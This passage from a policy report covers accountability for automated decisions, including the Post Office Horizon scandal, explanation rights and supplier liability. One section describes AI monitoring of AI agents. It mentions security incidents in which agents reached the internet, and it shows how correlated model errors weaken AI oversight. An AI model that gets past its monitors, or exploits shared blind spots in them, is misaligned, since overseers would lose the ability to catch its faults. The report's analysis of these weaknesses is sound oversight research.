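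In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the test is mostly about formal authority. Under the FCC's rules, the company's estimates and the resulting rate take effect if the agency does nothing for 14 days. An agency could meet the constitutional standard while approving every figure it receives. A government that relies on a private AI evaluator should therefore treat the ruling as a minimum. It also needs staff who can question the evaluator's findings, and a rule that silence does not count as approval. The doctrine limits only the government, so it does not apply when one private company hires another.

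### AI systems as checkers

AI companies already leave much of their checking to other AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models.

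The volume of records makes it hard to avoid delegating the checking. After finding a fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million matches. This turned up the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

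Like a second human reader, a second AI checker adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If the second instead misses 60% of the faults that the first missed, both will miss 6%:

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Out of 10,000 faults, 600 get past both models, instead of the 100 that would if their errors were independent. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, since each still misses 10%. A less accurate second checker can work better. If a set of fixed rules missed 30% of faults, independently of the first model, 3% would get past both, half as many as with the second model.

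Models do share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The 60% in the example is instead how often the second model fails when the first one does. Some agreement is also expected by chance, since two models guessing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did the most accurate models from different companies. Buying the second checker from another supplier may therefore help less than it seems.

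*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem when one model grades another. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and mistakes became more similar as models improved. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so a deployer should measure how often its own models make the same mistakes on its own cases.

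The council could do this with seeded errors. If it plants 1,000 and the first checker misses 100, it should give those 100 to the second checker. If the second catches 90, the two are close to independent. If the second catches only 40, the council would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as comparing the rent on the form with the lease, or having an officer read a random sample of the claims that both models passed.

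## Giving people a way to challenge, and settling who answers

Even with good reviewers and outside checkers, the council will refuse some claims wrongly. The tenant may be the only person with evidence of the mistake, such as a lease that the service misread. The council can use that evidence only if the tenant knows what to dispute and an official is willing to look at it. The people who ran Britain's post offices spent years disputing a computer's figures without knowing exactly what to challenge or finding an official willing to look.

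### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed, ran the branches under contract. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

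Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a subpostmaster serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a cash delivery of £8,000. The screen did not clear, and further key presses recorded the same delivery three more times, so the software showed a £24,000 shortfall.

Subpostmasters could not search Fujitsu's records for such faults, and they had to accept Horizon's figures to keep trading. Some could not pay the shortfalls Horizon showed, so they signed accounts they knew were wrong, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem.

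In England and Wales any person or company can bring a private prosecution. The Post Office did so routinely, although it was also the alleged victim and the investigator, and controlled the defence's access to the computer evidence. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions, some brought by other authorities. Many subpostmasters went to prison.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers asked for more of Horizon's data, and her expert questioned whether the system was reliable. A Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, testified for the prosecution. Earlier that year, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed a bug affecting about 60 branches and warned in their notes that it could affect court cases, but nobody told Misra's lawyers. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant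 when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not pass this advice to people who had already been convicted, and their lawyers obtained it only in 2020. The Post Office also denied for years that anyone could change a branch's accounts remotely, although Fujitsu's staff could do so without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

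Subpostmasters who fought alone had little chance of proving any of this. Lee Castleton lost a civil case in 2007 over a shortfall of about £26,000, and an order to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. A group of 555 claimants led by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, had outside funding to pay for experts and a long dispute over documents. The Post Office at first resisted handing over Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the group eventually obtained thousands of entries.

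In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal and funding costs. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending itself over Horizon (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

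### The presumption that computers work

Subpostmasters also faced a legal obstacle. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's records in court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant shows that the computer may have been faulty, the party relying on its records has to prove that it was working. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant usually cannot show this without access to the system.

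It is uncertain how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, as far as its author knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a subpostmaster's case. According to DIGIT, the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court.

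The government is right that disclosure mattered more in Misra's case. Her lawyers already suspected Horizon, and under the old rule a reassuring statement from Fujitsu might have satisfied the court. But the presumption still determines who loses when the records are missing or nobody can interpret them, and a defendant should not go to prison because the prosecutor's supplier kept poor records.

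According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, peers proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to work through court rules.

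Progress since then has been modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record concern about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove that a computer worked in every case. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The drafts promote compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence, one of which is proof that the information people gave a computer was accurate, but this doesn't establish whether the computer processed it correctly. The rules the committee made in June left the hearsay rules unchanged, and Parliament passed the Victims and Courts Act without removing the presumption.

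The committee's concern is reasonable, because courts handle huge numbers of computer records that nobody disputes. The peers' amendment largely met it by requiring proof only after a reasonable challenge. The rules could also require prosecutors to hand over a system's error log and change history whenever its output is central to the case, so that defendants have something to base a challenge on.

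Redress is also incomplete. By late 2025 the government had paid more than £1.2 billion to over 9,000 people, and those whose convictions had been quashed could choose a fixed payment of £600,000. But the 2024 statute left out about 100 subpostmasters prosecuted by the benefits department, which was still reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Flinders, 2026). The Post Office was also opposing the first appeal over Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group had criticised its objections. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

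### What a person needs to contest a decision

People cannot contest a system they do not know about. *The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) warns that people often learn that an automated system affected them only after something has gone wrong or become a public controversy. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) describes one reason. An organisation can claim that its staff make the decisions, conclude that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply, and tell people nothing about the software. The people affected then have no way to discover that the claim is false.

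In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) propose that agencies give two kinds of notice. The public should hear about a system before the agency decides to adopt it, so that people can object before it harms anyone. Each affected person should then learn that software played a part in their case, how the agency reached the decision and what they would have to show to change it.

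For a tenant whose claim the council has refused, that could mean a letter with the following information.

| What the tenant needs | What the letter could contain | What the tenant can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Software selected your claim for inquiry, and an officer refused it" | Ask how far the officer relied on the software |
| The factors that mattered | "The rent on your form is £200 higher than on your lease" | Explain that the rent has gone up |
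| The data used | A copy of the form and the lease, with their dates | Point out that the lease is last year's |
| A fresh decision | The name of an officer who has not seen the claim, and a deadline for a reply | Send the new lease to someone who can approve the claim |

The new officer should ask whether the tenant is entitled to support, and should have the authority to pay it. If the officer asks only whether the software ran correctly, the tenant will lose even when the score was a poor reason to refuse the claim. Landau and colleagues add that people must be able to raise relevant facts the software did not use. If the legal test for a treatment is medical necessity, for example, patients must be able to prove it with evidence beyond the factors in the software.

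They also want agencies to be able to reproduce a disputed decision, which is another reason to keep case-level logs. Contractors should not be able to use trade secrets to block challenges, the way SAS's secrecy blocked those of Houston's teachers.

These rights are of little use if people find it too hard to exercise them. A tenant may have to take time off work, find free legal help and read a complicated form. The council can reduce the burden by accepting challenges over the telephone and continuing to pay until it has answered. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits. A later hearing would leave them without income while they prepared for it.

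Some faults are too general for an individual appeal, and a court may have to examine the whole system. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose audits of government algorithms as part of the duty of candour, which requires public bodies to be open with the court when someone challenges their decisions. Such an audit would help only if someone other than the department or its supplier carried it out, since the courts that convicted subpostmasters also had an expert, but from Fujitsu, which supplied the Post Office's software.

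### Explanations and trade secrets

European law now gives people a stronger right to an explanation, after a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet would not properly explain the assessment, citing trade secrets.

In case C‑203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

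The council could follow this suggestion by telling a tenant that the score would have been 34, not 87, if the rent on the form had matched the lease. The tenant would then know which document to check. But the council can choose among many such statements, and some are less useful. "Your score would have been lower if you had lived in another district" may be true and could support a claim of discrimination, but it gives the tenant nothing to correct. The council should report the factors that made the most difference, including any that embarrass it.

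The ruling does not make companies publish their trade secrets, but a company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country also cannot have a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. SCHUFA, the German credit scorer, had withheld its factors and weights on its own authority, which this procedure would no longer allow.

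This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on regulators and judges being able to tell whether information is really valuable to competitors. It can also be slow. CK had already won before the Austrian data protection authority and a court, and was still trying to enforce the result when the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions miss. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the deployer must still explain it even if an officer signed it.

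Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision. That right has to come from other law, such as the GDPR or the rules on benefit appeals. The article also makes the deployer explain a system that it may not understand as the supplier does, so deployers need contracts that require the supplier to help with explanations. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the proposed postponement of the rules on those systems may delay its practical effect.

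### What appeals reveal about errors

A council that explains its refusals well will receive better appeals, but it still cannot measure its error rate from those appeals. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims, 100 tenants appeal, and the council reverses 80 of those refusals. Even if every appeal is decided correctly, the council doesn't know how many of the other 9,900 refusals were wrong. Its error rate could be anywhere from 0.8% (80 in 10,000), if none of them were, to 99.8% (9,980 in 10,000), if all of them were.

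Neither the 0.8% nor the 80% of appeals that succeeded is the error rate. A supporter of the system could quote the first figure, and a critic could quote the second, as many accounts of nH Predict do with its reversals.

The council can narrow the range by having new officers decide a random sample of 200 unappealed refusals again. If 30 were wrong, the error rate among unappealed refusals is probably between 11% and 21%, with 15% as the best estimate. At 15%, there would be about 1,485 wrongful refusals that nobody appealed. Adding the 80 reversals would bring the total to about 1,565, so appeals would have corrected only about one wrongful refusal in 20.

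The officers should contact the tenants in the sample, because their files may be missing facts that would change the decisions. If several of the wrongful refusals share a cause, the council can search its logs for similar cases without waiting for more appeals.

The success rate of appeals is also a bad target. If a longer form cut the number of appeals from 100 to 40, and 36 succeeded, the success rate would rise from 80% to 90% while the number of tenants who got their money fell from 80 to 36. If an easier procedure instead produced 1,000 appeals and 500 reversals, the success rate would fall to 50%, but the council would correct more than six times as many mistakes.

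Landau and colleagues recommend monitoring challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. A low rate is much less informative. Many subpostmasters covered their shortfalls from savings or loans, and some pleaded guilty to avoid a more serious charge. The Post Office could see all of these as cases in which Horizon had been right.

### The moral crumple zone

The people closest to the terminal were the first to suffer from Horizon's errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued in a 2019 paper that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

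One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to believe it was closed. The light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Early accounts blamed the operators for misunderstanding the display.

In a more recent case, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

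Vasquez was partly to blame. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and treated her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. But they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to guard against complacency. Vasquez could only have watched the road more carefully, while Uber could have changed the software, restored the brakes or put a second person in the car.

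The council should apply the same reasoning to its officers. An officer who had an hour for a claim and never opened the file should answer for that, but one who had eleven minutes and an unexplained score should not be blamed for missing an error the council had made hard to find. Before considering discipline for a serious mistake, the council should establish what the officer could have seen and done. Officers who expect to be blamed for every error also have a reason to hide the ones they notice.

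### When the supplier can be sued

Organisations are easier to hold responsible than individual reviewers, but the supplier and the deployer may each blame the other. An American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, is testing whether a supplier can be liable for decisions made by its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability.

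Workday replied that it only provides tools and that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly given it a traditional part of hiring, screening out some applicants and recommending others. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet, which only sorts applicants according to the employer's instructions. She was also concerned that if the law treated software differently from a human doing the same job, employers could weaken discrimination law by handing decisions to software.

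In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period. In July Lin extended the group to people whose applications went through HiredScore, a screening product Workday had bought. These rulings decided who could join the case and on what theory, but not whether the software discriminated. Workday could still argue later that the applicants' situations were too different for a single case.

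The agency theory fits this report's definition of delegation well because it depends on what the supplier's system does in practice. It is less helpful where a supplier provides one piece of information among many. Applicants must still prove discrimination, which requires data that Workday and its customers hold.

The European Union has made it easier to sue suppliers, but only for some kinds of harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on the supplier's own computers. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update, and cannot use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

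Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets, if the claimant has a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or its connection to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or connection is likely. Subpostmasters in English courts faced almost the opposite presumption, that the computer was working properly.

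However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could use it, but a tenant who lost £2,000 in rent support ordinarily could not. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. People harmed by a wrong score therefore still rely mainly on data protection, discrimination and administrative law, and on each country's general negligence rules.

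### Dividing liability by who can prevent the error

One way to assign liability is to place it on whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply. Suppose twenty councils use the same scoring service, and a coding fault causes 1,000 wrongful refusals a year in total, costing the tenants £2,000 each. The harm comes to £2 million a year, or £100,000 per council. The supplier could find the fault with a £50,000 test. Each council could find it with its own £30,000 test, but testing at all twenty would cost £600,000.

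If only the councils are liable, each has a good reason to spend the £30,000, and together they will pay twelve times what the supplier's test would have cost. Making the supplier liable gives it a good reason to run the cheaper test. The councils could instead require that test in their contracts, and it would matter less who was liable at the start. But they would have to know the test was needed, and a large supplier may refuse the term or cap what it will pay.

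Making only the supplier liable creates the opposite problem. A supplier cannot stop a council from setting a reckless threshold, giving officers three minutes per claim or using the score to decide evictions. If the council were not liable for any resulting harm, it would have less reason to prevent it.

| Cause of the error | Who can best prevent it | Who should bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
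| A coding mistake or an untested update | Supplier | Supplier |
| A threshold that refuses too many honest tenants | Council | Council |
| Too little time for review | Council | Council |
| A known weakness that the supplier did not disclose | Supplier | Supplier |
| A disclosed weakness that the council ignored | Council | Council |
| Poor performance on local claims that neither side tested | Both | Shared |

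The tenant should not have to work out which row applies. The fairest arrangement is for the council to compensate the tenant in full, because the council made the decision and the tenant knows how to contact it. The council can then recover the supplier's share from the supplier. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the council should bear the loss because it chose the supplier. A tenant should also be able to sue the supplier directly where the supplier effectively made the decision, as Mobley alleges Workday did.

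Suppliers can fairly object that liability could expose them to claims over uses they never intended, and that small firms might raise their prices or leave the market. Their liability should therefore exclude uses the contract forbids and weaknesses they clearly disclosed. Insurance can spread the cost of rare failures. If a supplier still cannot afford to cover the harm its faults are likely to cause, its low price was misleading, because tenants were bearing some of that harm.

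The two organisations may also dispute the cause, in which case it makes sense to count missing evidence against whichever of them should have kept it. A supplier that cannot show which version of the software ran should bear the loss from a suspected software fault, and a council that cannot show what its officers examined should bear the loss from a suspected failure of review. Both would then have a financial reason to keep the records that tenants need.

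In the Horizon scandal, subpostmasters first paid for failures they could not prevent, and taxpayers later funded most of the redress. Fujitsu's European head told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute. If a contract had divided these costs in advance, both the Post Office and Fujitsu would have had a reason to investigate the first unexplained shortfalls.
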